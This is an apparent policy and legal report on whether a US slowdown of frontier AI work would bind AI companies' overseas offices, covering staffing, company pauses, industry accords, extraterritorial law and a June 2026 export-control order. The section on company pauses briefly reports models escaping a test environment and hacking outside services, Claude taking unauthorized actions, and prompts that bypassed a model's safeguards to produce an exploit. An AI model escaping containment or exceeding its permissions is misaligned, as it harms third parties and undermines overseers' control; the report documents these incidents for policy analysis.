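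OpenAI opened a Tokyo office in 2024, led by the former head of Amazon Web Services in Japan. Anthropic opened one in 2025 under Hidetoshi Tojo, who had run the Japanese business of Snowflake, a data company. Both managers had experience selling software to Japanese firms. The offices may employ engineers who adapt products to the Japanese language, but neither company has described Tokyo as a place where it trains frontier models.

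OpenAI's Paris office, announced in 2024, also appears to focus on customers, partnerships and policy. Paris has plenty of AI researchers, so OpenAI could probably start a research team there. Until it does, an order that stopped OpenAI's frontier work would leave the jobs of its Paris and Tokyo staff mostly unchanged.

### Meta after the 2025 reorganisation

Meta's research division, now called Fundamental AI Research (FAIR), opened a laboratory in Paris in 2015, long before OpenAI or Anthropic began research in Europe. Yann LeCun, the French computer scientist who founded the division, led it from New York.

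Meta's Paris office later led core model training, which the other companies' foreign offices are not known to have done. In February 2023 FAIR released LLaMA, the first of Meta's Llama language models. Most of the 14 authors on the paper introducing it worked in Paris. They trained the largest version in about three weeks on 2,048 Nvidia chips, a small cluster by current standards, and it was competitive with much larger models.

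Two of the 14 authors, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, left Meta within months to start Mistral AI, now France's best-known AI developer, with Arthur Mensch of DeepMind. By May 2025, only three of the 14 were still at Meta, according to Business Insider. Meta had also moved work on later Llama models to a group that built AI products and took more of its direction from California.

Meta reorganised this work again in the summer of 2025, after Llama 4 had disappointed. It created a division called Meta Superintelligence Labs under Alexandr Wang, a start-up founder, and soon divided it into four groups. One of them, TBD Lab, took over the most capable models, while FAIR continued as a separate group for longer-term research. In October Meta cut about 600 jobs from the division's FAIR, product and infrastructure teams, but none from TBD Lab. It gave no breakdown by country, so the number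 of jobs lost in Paris or London is uncertain. But Meta clearly protected TBD Lab, the group closest to frontier work, which is based at its California headquarters, while cutting FAIR, which has long been established in Europe.

LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 and founded AMI Labs, which is headquartered in Paris and raised about $1 billion in March 2026. His departure probably had little direct effect on Meta's frontier work, because he had not managed the Llama models and had argued for years that language models alone would not lead to human-level intelligence. But Meta's Paris researchers lost their most influential supporter in the company, and they can now move to AMI Labs or Mistral without leaving the city.

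In the months around the reorganisation, the Paris laboratory still had people who could train a model. FAIR released DINOv3, a large model for analysing images, in August 2025, and Code World Model, a 32-billion-parameter language model for programming, in September. Many of the researchers behind both models worked in Paris. Neither model competed with the best general-purpose models, but building them took many of the skills that a frontier training run needs, including preparing huge datasets and keeping a long run stable. The October cuts and later departures may have weakened these teams.

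Meta's researchers in London helped to develop retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model looks up documents before it answers. Their 2020 paper named the method, which chatbots now use widely. But three prominent members of the London group, Tim Rocktäschel, Sebastian Riedel and Edward Grefenstette, later moved to Google DeepMind (Grefenstette by way of another company). Meta still has a large London office, but much of it builds products, and its current role in training Meta's best models is unclear.

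Zurich has the clearest link to frontier work. Meta's research there grew out of a team it hired in 2016 to help virtual-reality headsets track their own position. Beyer, Kolesnikov and Zhai joined Meta's superintelligence effort in 2025, and Beyer stayed in Zurich, giving Meta someone there with recent experience at two frontier developers. Zurich matters for its researchers, but even if all three stayed, they could not run Meta's frontier work without a much larger team in California.

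### Which offices could take on more frontier work

OpenAI's London office looks best placed to take on more work quickly. It is already responsible for data and evaluation, and its staff have worked on a released frontier model. If OpenAI's head office could no longer run experiments on training data or new evaluations, London could take over some of them. Post-training would be the next easiest work to move, because alignment researchers already do a good deal of it. Pretraining the next flagship model would require people that London isn't known to have.

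Anthropic's Zurich office has a clear role in core training but only about 20 people. Its London office has ten times the staff, including a research group of unknown size. Together they could probably take on a meaningful share of post-training. In a few years they would be a more plausible replacement for part of the San Francisco office, if Anthropic fills its new offices mainly with researchers rather than the sales staff it is also hiring.

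Meta's Paris researchers have more experience training whole models than their small role in the company's current frontier work suggests. Meta could give them a larger role if a slowdown stopped TBD Lab in California. But Meta has spent three years moving this work away from Paris, and many of the people who could have done it now work for Mistral, AMI Labs or other competitors.

The number of people needed also depends on how new the model is. In a discussion OpenAI published in April 2025, Alex Paino, who worked on pretraining GPT-4.5, estimated that five to ten people using the company's later software and knowledge could retrain GPT-4, then two years old. GPT-4.5 had taken a far larger team. On that estimate, a 30-person office with enough chips and full access to the company's code could repeat an old frontier run, but it would struggle to produce a better model than the one its head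 office had just been forbidden to train.

The Tokyo offices of OpenAI and Anthropic have almost nobody who could take on a frontier training project. On present evidence, the same is true of both companies' Paris offices and Anthropic's offices in Munich and Milan. It may also be true of OpenAI's Zurich office, depending on whom it has hired since 2025. All of these offices have desks, managers and a legal presence, which could make it easier to receive researchers from California, but they could do little frontier work until those researchers arrived.

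## Would a US slowdown bind an overseas office through its parent company?

A US-only slowdown that bound the parent company would usually stop frontier work at its overseas offices too, even where US law did not apply to those offices directly. The parent controls the offices' models, money and computers, and can withdraw all three from California. The effect would be weaker if the law limited only activity on US soil, or if it covered American companies but not their foreign subsidiaries. A host government can also order a subsidiary to continue its work, as France did in 1982 in a dispute over a Soviet gas pipeline.

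### Company pauses

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused parts of their work in the summer of 2026, and both defined the pause by model and type of work. OpenAI acted after its models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company stopped reinforcement learning (RL) for two weeks on the newest models it planned to release and put its largest planned RL run on hold. It also temporarily stopped frontier models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, and reviewed each workload before letting it resume.

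The announcement names no office or country. A London engineer working on one of those models would have had to stop when a colleague in San Francisco did. OpenAI's new monitoring similarly covers all RL training of the company's most capable models. If staff can't dismiss a serious alert within 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the job, wherever the person who started it works.

Anthropic used similar terms. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it paused external cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models. For several weeks, it also paused the riskier RL environments (sets of tasks that a model attempts for a score) used to train those models. Anthropic told Axios that it needed the time to add real-time monitoring and strengthen its test environments (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). Anthropic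 has advertised a cybersecurity RL job in Zurich, and such a pause would interrupt that kind of work.

An overseas office can still have plenty of work during a pause like this. OpenAI continued smaller training runs and evaluations, and moved its safety and alignment work to the more secure systems first. Evaluation and alignment are two of the four research areas it has assigned to London, so the London office may have lost less work than San Francisco.

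But a company can lift its own pause whenever it likes, and it can drop a promise to pause. Anthropic committed to stop training powerful models if their abilities outgrew its ability to control them, and withdrew that commitment in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). A company's own pause therefore binds its London office as much as its California one, but only for as long as head office chooses to keep it.

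### Agreements among companies

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is the closest thing to an industry agreement so far. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The companies promised to monitor their models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that monitoring, bring in an outside auditor, and put a board committee in charge of the whole system.

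The accord covers "every company that is training and deploying frontier models", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. Google DeepMind did not need to sign separately, because Google's chief executive signed and Google controls the London laboratory. The promise on monitoring would make little sense if a company could avoid it by training a model from another office.

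The accord does not slow anything down, though. It creates no regulatory requirements, and Trump called it morally binding. Business Standard's *US AI accord* noted that it sets up no common auditor and no single testing method. The accord lets London researchers do as much frontier work as they like, provided the promised controls are in place.

Proposals for an agreement on pace are less developed. The July 2026 employee statement, "Pacing the Frontier", did not ask any company to slow down at the time, Nolan reported. Its signatories, who included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment, wanted governments to develop the tools for a slowdown first. In an August post, Anthropic went a little further and called for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing" as soon as possible.

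Overseas offices make it harder to keep a slowdown agreement legal and to verify it. Competitors that agree to hold back their products may break antitrust law. Congress could exempt them in the United States, but British competition law also covers agreements that companies carry out in Britain, so a pact that restrained London staff might need approval there too. An auditor who visited only American sites could miss a training run on rented machines in Norway, so the auditor would need records of everything the company trains, anywhere.

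A limit on how capable a model may be, such as the one OpenAI has proposed, would be easier to apply abroad than a limit on activity at named sites. Because it would cover the model itself, a company could not avoid it by moving the work.

### The presumption that US law stops at the border

Laws are more complicated, because US courts start by assuming that Congress legislates for the United States. The leading case is *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010). Australian investors had bought the bank's shares in Australia and lost money when it wrote down the value of a mortgage business in Florida. They sued in New York under the main US law against securities fraud. The Supreme Court ruled against them: "When a statute gives no clear indication of an extraterritorial application, it has none."

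Congress can give that indication, and did so within a month. The Dodd-Frank Act let the government bring fraud cases over foreign share deals if significant steps in the fraud took place in the United States or the fraud had a foreseeable and substantial effect there.

In an earlier example, the Court held in 1991 that the federal law against employment discrimination did not protect an American who worked in Saudi Arabia for a US company. Congress amended the law that November, and it now covers US citizens who work abroad for American employers or for foreign companies that American employers control. To assess control, courts look at shared management, connected operations, central control of labour relations, and common ownership or finances. The London subsidiaries of AI companies would easily meet that test. Congress also added an exception for when obeying the US rule would break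 the host country's law.

Even a statute that doesn't mention foreign countries can affect an overseas office. Since *RJR Nabisco v. European Community* in 2016, courts have asked what conduct such a statute is concerned with and whether that conduct took place in the United States. If Congress forbade any person to train a model above a certain size, without mentioning training abroad, a British subsidiary that trained one on a computer in Norway could argue that the law did not apply to it. Its parent would have a weaker argument if managers in San Francisco had approved the run, paid for it and sent the weights, because they would have acted in the United States. Federal courts can also order a company under their jurisdiction to stop doing something abroad.

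### Laws that cover foreign subsidiaries, and laws that don't

The sanctions on Iran show how Congress can remove the doubt. Until 2012 they covered US companies and their foreign branches but generally not subsidiaries incorporated abroad. Halliburton, for instance, had done oilfield work in Iran through a subsidiary registered in the Cayman Islands. Congress closed this gap in the Iran Threat Reduction and Syria Human Rights Act. Under the Treasury's rule, a foreign entity that a US person owns or controls may not knowingly do business with Iran that the US person could not do. The rule applies if the US person meets any one of these conditions:

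- It holds at least half of the entity's shares, by votes or by value.
- It holds a majority of the seats on the board.
- It otherwise controls the entity's actions, policies or personnel decisions.

If the subsidiary breaks the rule, the US parent pays the civil penalty. A training limit drafted this way would cover DeepMind Technologies Limited and OpenAI's British subsidiary. Alphabet owns DeepMind through a British holding company, but the limit would still apply because Alphabet controls both companies.

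Most other US sanctions programmes use a narrower definition, which covers US citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, companies organised under US law and their foreign branches, and anyone in the United States. A training limit with this wording would bind a London branch but not a London subsidiary, though American citizens on the subsidiary's staff would have to stay out of the forbidden work. Some programmes also forbid US persons to approve, finance or otherwise help with a foreign company's deal that they could not do themselves. Under a clause like that, the subsidiary could train a model, but nobody at head office could help it.

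Under the narrower definition, the limit would apply to the work of any DeepMind researcher in London whose employer is an Alphabet company incorporated in the US, because that researcher works directly for a US person.

Lawmakers have already used such definitions for AI. The U.S. Senate bill *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act* (2025) would have banned trade in AI technology with China and added a definition of "United States person" to the federal criminal code. Treasury rules on American investment in Chinese AI and chips, in force since January 2025, take a third approach. They require a US parent to take all reasonable steps to stop a foreign company it controls from making an investment that the parent could not make itself.

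### The bills before Congress

Congress had passed no limit on training by the end of November 2026. The bill that comes closest is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. It would permanently ban AI that surpasses people across most fields or could disempower humanity, and it would pause advanced development until a new federal department had staff and safety rules. The House version covers systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations (individual calculations), according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. GPT-4, released in 2023, used about twice that, by outside estimates. During the pause nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system, so the bill would stop post-training as well as pretraining, though experiments on small models could continue.

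It is uncertain whether the pause would apply directly to a subsidiary in London. The sponsors say that "no person or entity" may develop superintelligence (Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). Courts don't read such general words as covering the whole world. In *Small v. United States* (2005), the Supreme Court held that a law on people "convicted in any court" did not cover a conviction in Japan. The sponsors also treat work abroad as a separate problem, to be addressed through international agreements, coordination with allies and export controls (Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary*). A British subsidiary's lawyers could cite this as a sign that the ban applies only within the US.

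Its American parent would be unwise to rely on that argument, which rests on a disputed reading of the statute, and few boards would take the risk. The penalties also cover attempts to circumvent the pause, which could well include an executive in California reassigning a forbidden run to London. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that decision-makers who recklessly broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and that the company could lose its authorisation to operate and forfeit the intellectual property involved.

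Other proposals would affect London's research much less, because they apply to models that customers already use. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). It covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and that an operator offers to others. London staff could therefore keep training an unreleased successor while the company shut down the current model. A bill drafted by Anthropic would let the Commerce Department ask a federal judge to block a model's release or use if it posed a near-term risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage (Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026)), but that power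 would not extend to training.

An older Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, would forbid companies to deploy "in interstate or foreign commerce" a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations unless they joined a federal testing programme, according to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. The phrase would cover a London subsidiary that sold its model to Americans. It probably would not cover training in London, since the Supreme Court held in *Morrison* that a general mention of foreign commerce does not make a statute apply abroad.

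All of these bills expire when the new Congress meets in January 2027, so their sponsors can change the wording if they reintroduce them. Sanders plans to reintroduce his, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. Democrats will control both chambers of the new Congress, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). But overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, and Trump has resisted new AI rules. Crowell & Moring considered the scope and timing of any law uncertain for that reason in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

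### Limits on American data centres

Some proposals would restrict what companies build in the United States. Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) in the U.S. Senate in March. According to Heffernan's *Democrats' AI Spending Curtailment*, an opinion piece hostile to the bill, the act would stop anyone from building or upgrading an AI data centre in the country, whoever owns it. One test for whether a site counts as an AI data centre is whether it has more than 20 megawatts of capacity and is designed for densely packed or liquid-cooled machines.

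The moratorium would not restrict a London office itself, but it would affect London and San Francisco alike, because both use the company's machines in the US and the company could not add to them. The company would not be entirely free to build in Britain instead, because the bill would also ban exports of AI computing hardware to countries without comparable laws, according to Heffernan.

Texas's grid pause of August 2026 was another restriction based on location. Such a measure applies to data centres according to where they draw their electricity, whatever the nationality of their users. Texas accounts for nearly 30% of the US data-centre capacity due to open in 2028, according to a SemiAnalysis figure that Heffernan cites, so a long pause there could leave a company's researchers on several continents short of computing power.

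### State laws

State frontier laws apply to models trained abroad but do little to slow them. California's covers any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, wherever the training takes place. Its heavier duties apply to developers whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million, so a company can't avoid them by putting its research in a British subsidiary. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. As the legislature first passed it, the act covered models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York, which would include a model trained in London once New Yorkers used it. Both laws mainly require companies to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Illinois has also legislated on frontier models.

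A state that wanted to slow training could instead restrict sales. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law that bans the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, even though farmers raise nearly all of those pigs in other states. California might similarly ban the sale of models trained above a certain size, including those trained in London. A company would then have to choose between the training run and its Californian customers. Opponents would challenge such a law, and Congress might override it. The Frontier Act, as introduced, would bar states from adding certain obligations for AI developers, although one of its sponsors has since outlined a version that keeps stricter state rules, Broadband Breakfast reported.

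### The Siberian pipeline dispute

The US government has tried before to stop US companies' foreign subsidiaries from working on a project that their host governments supported. In the early 1980s the Soviet Union was building a pipeline to carry Siberian gas to Western Europe, and European factories had orders for the pipeline's turbines and compressors. After Poland's communist government declared martial law in December 1981, President Reagan restricted US exports of oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union. On 18 June 1982 he extended the restrictions to equipment made abroad by subsidiaries of US companies and by foreign companies using American technology under licence.

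Dresser Industries, an engineering company in Dallas, owned a French subsidiary that had agreed to supply 21 compressors. Dresser told the subsidiary to obey the US government. On 23 August the French government requisitioned the subsidiary's services under a 1959 ordinance with criminal penalties and ordered it to deliver the compressors. Dresser asked a federal judge in Washington to protect it from US penalties, but the judge refused. Three days after the French order, the first three compressors left Le Havre on a Soviet ship. The US Commerce Department immediately cut the subsidiary off from American goods and technology.

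Other European governments resisted. Britain ordered four companies not to comply with the American restrictions, and the European Community protested that they violated international law. In September a Dutch court ordered the subsidiary of a Houston company to deliver seismic equipment bound for the Soviet Union. The Commerce Department penalised British, Italian and West German manufacturers as well. Reagan lifted the restrictions on 13 November, saying that the allies had agreed on a common approach to trade with the Soviet bloc. France denied joining any such agreement.

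The host governments prevailed, but conditions in Le Havre favoured them. The compressors were finished, the factory was in France, and French officials only needed to have them loaded onto a ship. Dresser's French engineers were in a much weaker position because they relied on technical data stored on a company computer in Pittsburgh, and the company cut off their access after the American order. An AI research office is much more like those engineers than like the compressors. Britain could order OpenAI's subsidiary to continue a training run, but the subsidiary could not comply if the weights and chips were in Texas.

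### Blocking laws

Britain acted in 1982 under its Protection of Trading Interests Act 1980, which is still in force. The act lets ministers forbid people doing business in Britain from complying with foreign trade measures that apply outside the foreign country and threaten British commercial interests. The European Union's 1996 blocking regulation forbids European companies from complying with specific US laws on Cuba and Iran, and the EU would have to add an American AI law to the list for the regulation to cover it. Switzerland's criminal code forbids anyone from carrying out official acts for a foreign state on Swiss soil without permission, which could keep American inspectors out of a Zurich office.

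These laws can leave a company facing penalties in both countries, but they don't give the subsidiary what it needs to work. A British minister could forbid Anthropic's London subsidiary to obey a US training ban, but would find it much harder to make the parent in San Francisco keep the subsidiary's accounts open. The parent would be committing an offence in the US if it did. It is also unclear whether Britain would want this confrontation over AI.

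A court could go further and take control of the subsidiary away from its parent. A French court did this in 1965, after the US Treasury told the Fruehauf Corporation of Detroit to stop its French subsidiary from supplying trailers for export to China. The subsidiary's French directors, who represented minority shareholders, argued that breaking the contract would ruin the company. The court appointed an administrator for three months to run the business and fulfil the order. AI companies generally own their foreign research subsidiaries outright, so no minority shareholder could bring the same case. Even if someone else did, an administrator in London would take over the office lease and some employment contracts but might not get access to the models.

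The table sets out how each form of slowdown would affect a London subsidiary that still depended on its US parent.

| Form of slowdown | Does it bind the London office? | What London could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Company's own pause | Yes, by instruction, until the company lifts it | Any work outside the pause, such as evaluations |
| Agreement among companies | Yes, if it covers everything the signatories control | Work below the agreed limit |
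| Federal training limit that doesn't mention foreign countries | Doubtful directly; probably through the parent | Little, unless it could work without help from the parent |
| Federal limit that covers controlled foreign companies | Yes, with penalties for the parent | Only work the law allows |
| Federal limit on US persons and their branches | Not as a subsidiary, but its American staff are bound | Work by other staff, if US managers may help or aren't needed |
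| Federal power over released models | Only for work on those models | Training of unreleased models |
| Limit on US data centres or training on US soil | Only when it uses American machines | Training on machines abroad, if it can get them |
| State transparency law | Yes, but mainly through reporting duties | All research |
| Export control on models | Depends on how the rule treats the company's own foreign staff | Work that needs no controlled model or technology |

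## Can US export controls cut an office off from its own company's models?

US export controls can cut an overseas office off from its own company's models, and did so in June 2026. The Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a licence before giving either of its two newest models to any foreigner, including its own employees. The controls lasted 18 days. They applied within the company because US export law covers whatever leaves the country or reaches a foreigner, regardless of who owns the recipient. No court has decided whether the letter was lawful. Export controls are much weaker against research that starts abroad.

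### How the rules treat a file sent to London

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) are the main US rules on sending civilian goods, software and technical know-how abroad. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs them under a 2018 statute, the Export Control Reform Act. Suppose an engineer in San Francisco wants to send a colleague in London the weights of a new model. Her company's lawyers would work through four questions:

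1. Is the item "subject to the EAR"? Almost everything in the United States is, and US-made items stay subject to the rules wherever they go. Weights trained in Texas are still subject to them on a London server. The main exclusion is for published information, so a company that puts a model's weights online for anyone to download takes them outside the EAR.
2. Do the EAR control this kind of transfer? Sending weights to London is an export, as it would be for a crate of machine parts.
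3. Does this item need a licence for this destination, recipient and use? BIS keeps a list of controlled items, and most things that aren't on it can go to Britain freely. But BIS can also require a licence because of who will receive an item or how they will use it. It can impose that requirement on one company by writing to it, in what lawyers call an is-informed letter.
4. Does an exception apply? If not, the company has to apply for a licence, and BIS can refuse it or attach conditions.

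The EAR also cover transfers within the United States. If an engineer there shows controlled technology or source code to a foreign person, the rules treat this as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. A "foreign person" is broadly anyone who is not a US citizen, a permanent resident (green-card holder) or a protected refugee or asylee. The table shows how the categories would apply to an AI company.

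| What happens | How the EAR classify it |
|---|---|
| San Francisco sends weights to the London office | Export to Britain |
| London forwards them to the Zurich office | Reexport to Switzerland |
| London gives them to another company in London | In-country transfer |
| An engineer in San Francisco shows source code to a French colleague on a work visa | Deemed export to France |
| A manager in London shows source code to an Indian colleague there | Deemed reexport to India |

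These categories apply regardless of ownership, so sending weights to a wholly owned foreign subsidiary or branch is still an export. A company can store strongly encrypted weights on a server in most foreign countries without exporting them, but giving someone there the key counts as a transfer, so storing the weights this way doesn't let local staff use them.

In normal times, US export controls hardly affect an AI company's work with its London office, because weights and training code generally need no licence for Britain. But the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can impose a licence requirement overnight by letter.

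### The order of 12 June 2026

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. It released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards against misuse in hacking, and gave Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, to a small group of organisations for defensive work. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon then found prompts that got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Anthropic said that much weaker models could do the same.

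Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June. In the letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic to apply for a licence before any export, reexport or in-country transfer of either model, including deemed exports. The requirement covered "any destination worldwide" and any foreign person "wherever located", according to the copy that Bloomberg saw and Business Standard reported. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, and wilful violations of the export statute can bring up to 20 years in prison.

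This wording covered the London office in two ways. A British researcher there was a foreign person, and London was a foreign destination, so even an American in that office could not lawfully receive the models. In San Francisco, access under the order depended on immigration status, so a German engineer on a work visa lost access but one with a green card did not.

Anthropic suspended both models for all users worldwide, although Lutnick had not ordered it to switch them off for Americans. It did so because the order took effect immediately and it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Its executives had less than 90 minutes to act, according to a New York Times report relayed in NDTV's *"What To Believe?" US Order On AI Models Leaves Anthropic Workers Confused*. The National Law Review called the order the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier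 model for national security reasons.

The government relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter that exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) reports that more than a hundred companies and some government agencies could then receive the model. The letter kept the requirement for Fable 5. On 30 June Commerce lifted the controls on both models, and customers got access back the next day, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026).

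Between the two letters, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and said the classifier blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. When the controls ended, Anthropic also promised the government expanded early access to some future models, significant compute for testing and dedicated staff for joint research. Commerce secured the product change, and Anthropic offered this cooperation, without a new law or a court order.

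### How Anthropic's foreign staff worked in the meantime

Anthropic has not published an account of what happened in its London or Zurich offices during those weeks. When Financial Express published *Claude Fable’s Indian origin CTO and CPO legally locked out* shortly after the order, the company had not commented on foreign employees' internal access to the models. *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, a Homeland Security Newswire commentary on the case, states that the shutdown prevented the company's foreign staff from using the models.

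The messages that the New York Times saw describe confusion among staff. Managers gave several different explanations in turn, and nearly a week later many employees still did not know why the government had acted. Rumours spread that the order had locked out Andrej Karpathy, who had joined the previous month to lead a pretraining research team. But he holds a green card and was exempt, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Top AI Scientist Locked Out*.

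Judging by the order's scope, Anthropic's London and Zurich offices could still use a strong model to write code, generate training data and run experiments, because the company's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed online. The offices could not lawfully post-train Fable 5 or Mythos 5, or test them for new weaknesses. The Zurich team, which works on Claude's training, may therefore have lost more of its work than the London sales staff, who could still sell older models.

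The letter's effect on unreleased models is less clear. It named "the Mythos or Fable models", which may or may not have included a successor trained from the same weights. A cautious lawyer would probably have kept foreign staff away from such a model until Commerce replied.

American employees in San Francisco may have kept working on both models, because the order did not apply to them and the shutdown Anthropic had announced was for customers and users. If so, the head office could keep improving a model that its London office could not access.

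The exemption of 26 June probably ended most of the difficulty in Europe. Fable 5 still formally needed a licence for four more days, but staff could use Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. But Anthropic's London staff may work for a British subsidiary, and a strict reading of "Anthropic's employees" could have excluded them from the exemption.

Two weeks is a short interruption for research that takes months. A permanent order would force Anthropic to obtain licences for its foreign staff or reassign them to older models, and other companies would have to consider whether they would receive similar orders. Before June, officials had suggested a general bar on foreign employees using frontier models at US labs but dropped the idea after the industry objected, according to reporting by The Information that Homeland Security Newswire cites. A presidential memorandum issued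 a week before the letter offered AI companies help vetting their personnel, which would make more sense if foreign staff were to keep their access.

### Was the order lawful?

Mayer Brown found two legal grounds in Lutnick's letter, and both are open to challenge. The broader one is a section of the Export Control Reform Act on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. It lets Commerce set interim controls and gives the example of informing a person that they need a licence, which supports the use of a letter. But the section applies to technologies officials have identified through a process involving several agencies and public comment, and Lutnick wrote three days after Anthropic released the models.

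The narrower ground is a rule that lets BIS tell a company it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown thought the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials some factual basis for this concern, but the firm knew of no precedent for using the rule to require a licence for every foreign person in every country. To apply it to a researcher in London who doesn't work for one of those services, the government would have to argue that the models could leak through her.

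It is also unclear whether the letter could control a model. Under the EAR, "technology" means information required to develop, produce or use some other item, such as a blueprint for a turbine. Commerce did not identify an item that requires Fable 5 in this way. It could instead call the weights software, but the deemed-export rule covers source code, which people can read, and not object code, the compiled form that machines run. Weights look more like object code. If a court agreed, Commerce would have trouble using that rule against foreign staff in San Francisco, though sending the weights to London would still be an export.

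The most important doubt for London concerns remote access. When a researcher in London uses a model over a network, its weights stay in an American data centre. BIS had long said that such use was not an export. Mayer Brown cites three BIS opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that industry has widely relied on and that were still on BIS's website when it issued the order. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes BIS's advice that "the service of providing computational capacity would not be subject to the EAR".

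On the older view, a London employee could keep asking Claude questions but would need a licence to receive its weights or any controlled source code. Many research jobs fall between these cases. An engineer in London who starts a post-training run in Texas may never download the weights, but she can change them, and the cloud-computing opinions were not written for cases like hers. Under the June letter, she would have needed a licence regardless.

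The Remote Access Security Act, a bill Congress had not passed by November 2026, would give BIS explicit power over remote access to controlled items. BIS had supported the bill, according to WilmerHale, which suggests that officials once thought they needed it. The government could reply that a bill may only confirm an existing power, but this is a weak answer to three contrary opinions.

BIS has since claimed more authority over remote access. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips when the exporter knows that a data centre will use them to provide large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. According to BIS (2026), the aim is to stop these companies from getting around chip controls by renting machines in third countries. A US company's London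 office is not such a customer, because its parent is American. But WilmerHale doubted that BIS had the statutory authority for every part of the rule. If a court upheld it, the court might also be more willing to uphold controls on remote access to models.

Anthropic called the June order disproportionate, but it complied and negotiated. It had filed confidentially for a stock-market listing a few weeks earlier, a bad time to sue the government. One of its customers, Legion LegalTech, sued instead. Legion is a US legal-software company with employees in Canada, and it had built its product on Fable 5. It filed *Legion LegalTech v. United States* in Washington on 23 June and asked the court to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026). Legion argued, among other things, that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US*,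 2026).

That case was hard to bring because the act exempts most export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law companies normally use to challenge federal agencies. So Legion had to show that Commerce had gone beyond what Congress allowed, which is harder than showing that it had acted unreasonably.

No judge ruled on the argument. Legion dropped the suit once Anthropic restored access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, published by Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion. Shutzer, one of its lawyers, complained that an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". Commerce could therefore send a similar letter at any time. The recipient would have little case law to rely on and would have to obey while it sued, unless a judge suspended the order. Such an order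 can achieve its purpose in two or three weeks, before a court has heard much of the case.

### Research that begins abroad

The June order restricted access to two finished models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Commerce did not tell Anthropic to stop training, and American staff in California could have begun work on a successor immediately. The order also did not prevent anyone in London from starting a new model without using those two.

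Whether the EAR could apply to that new model depends on what goes into it. The rules cover items made abroad in two main cases. The first is when controlled US content makes up more than a minimum share of the item's value, usually 25%, counting only content that would itself need a licence for the item's destination. The second is when the item is the "direct product" of certain US technology or equipment and BIS has written a rule for that kind of product. BIS has used such rules to control chips made in Taiwan with American tools.

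A model that a London team trained from scratch on machines in Norway would probably fall outside both. The free software libraries that most AI researchers use are published, so they don't count as controlled content. US controls do cover the chips, which affects whether the team can get machines, but no BIS rule in force extends those controls to weights trained on them.

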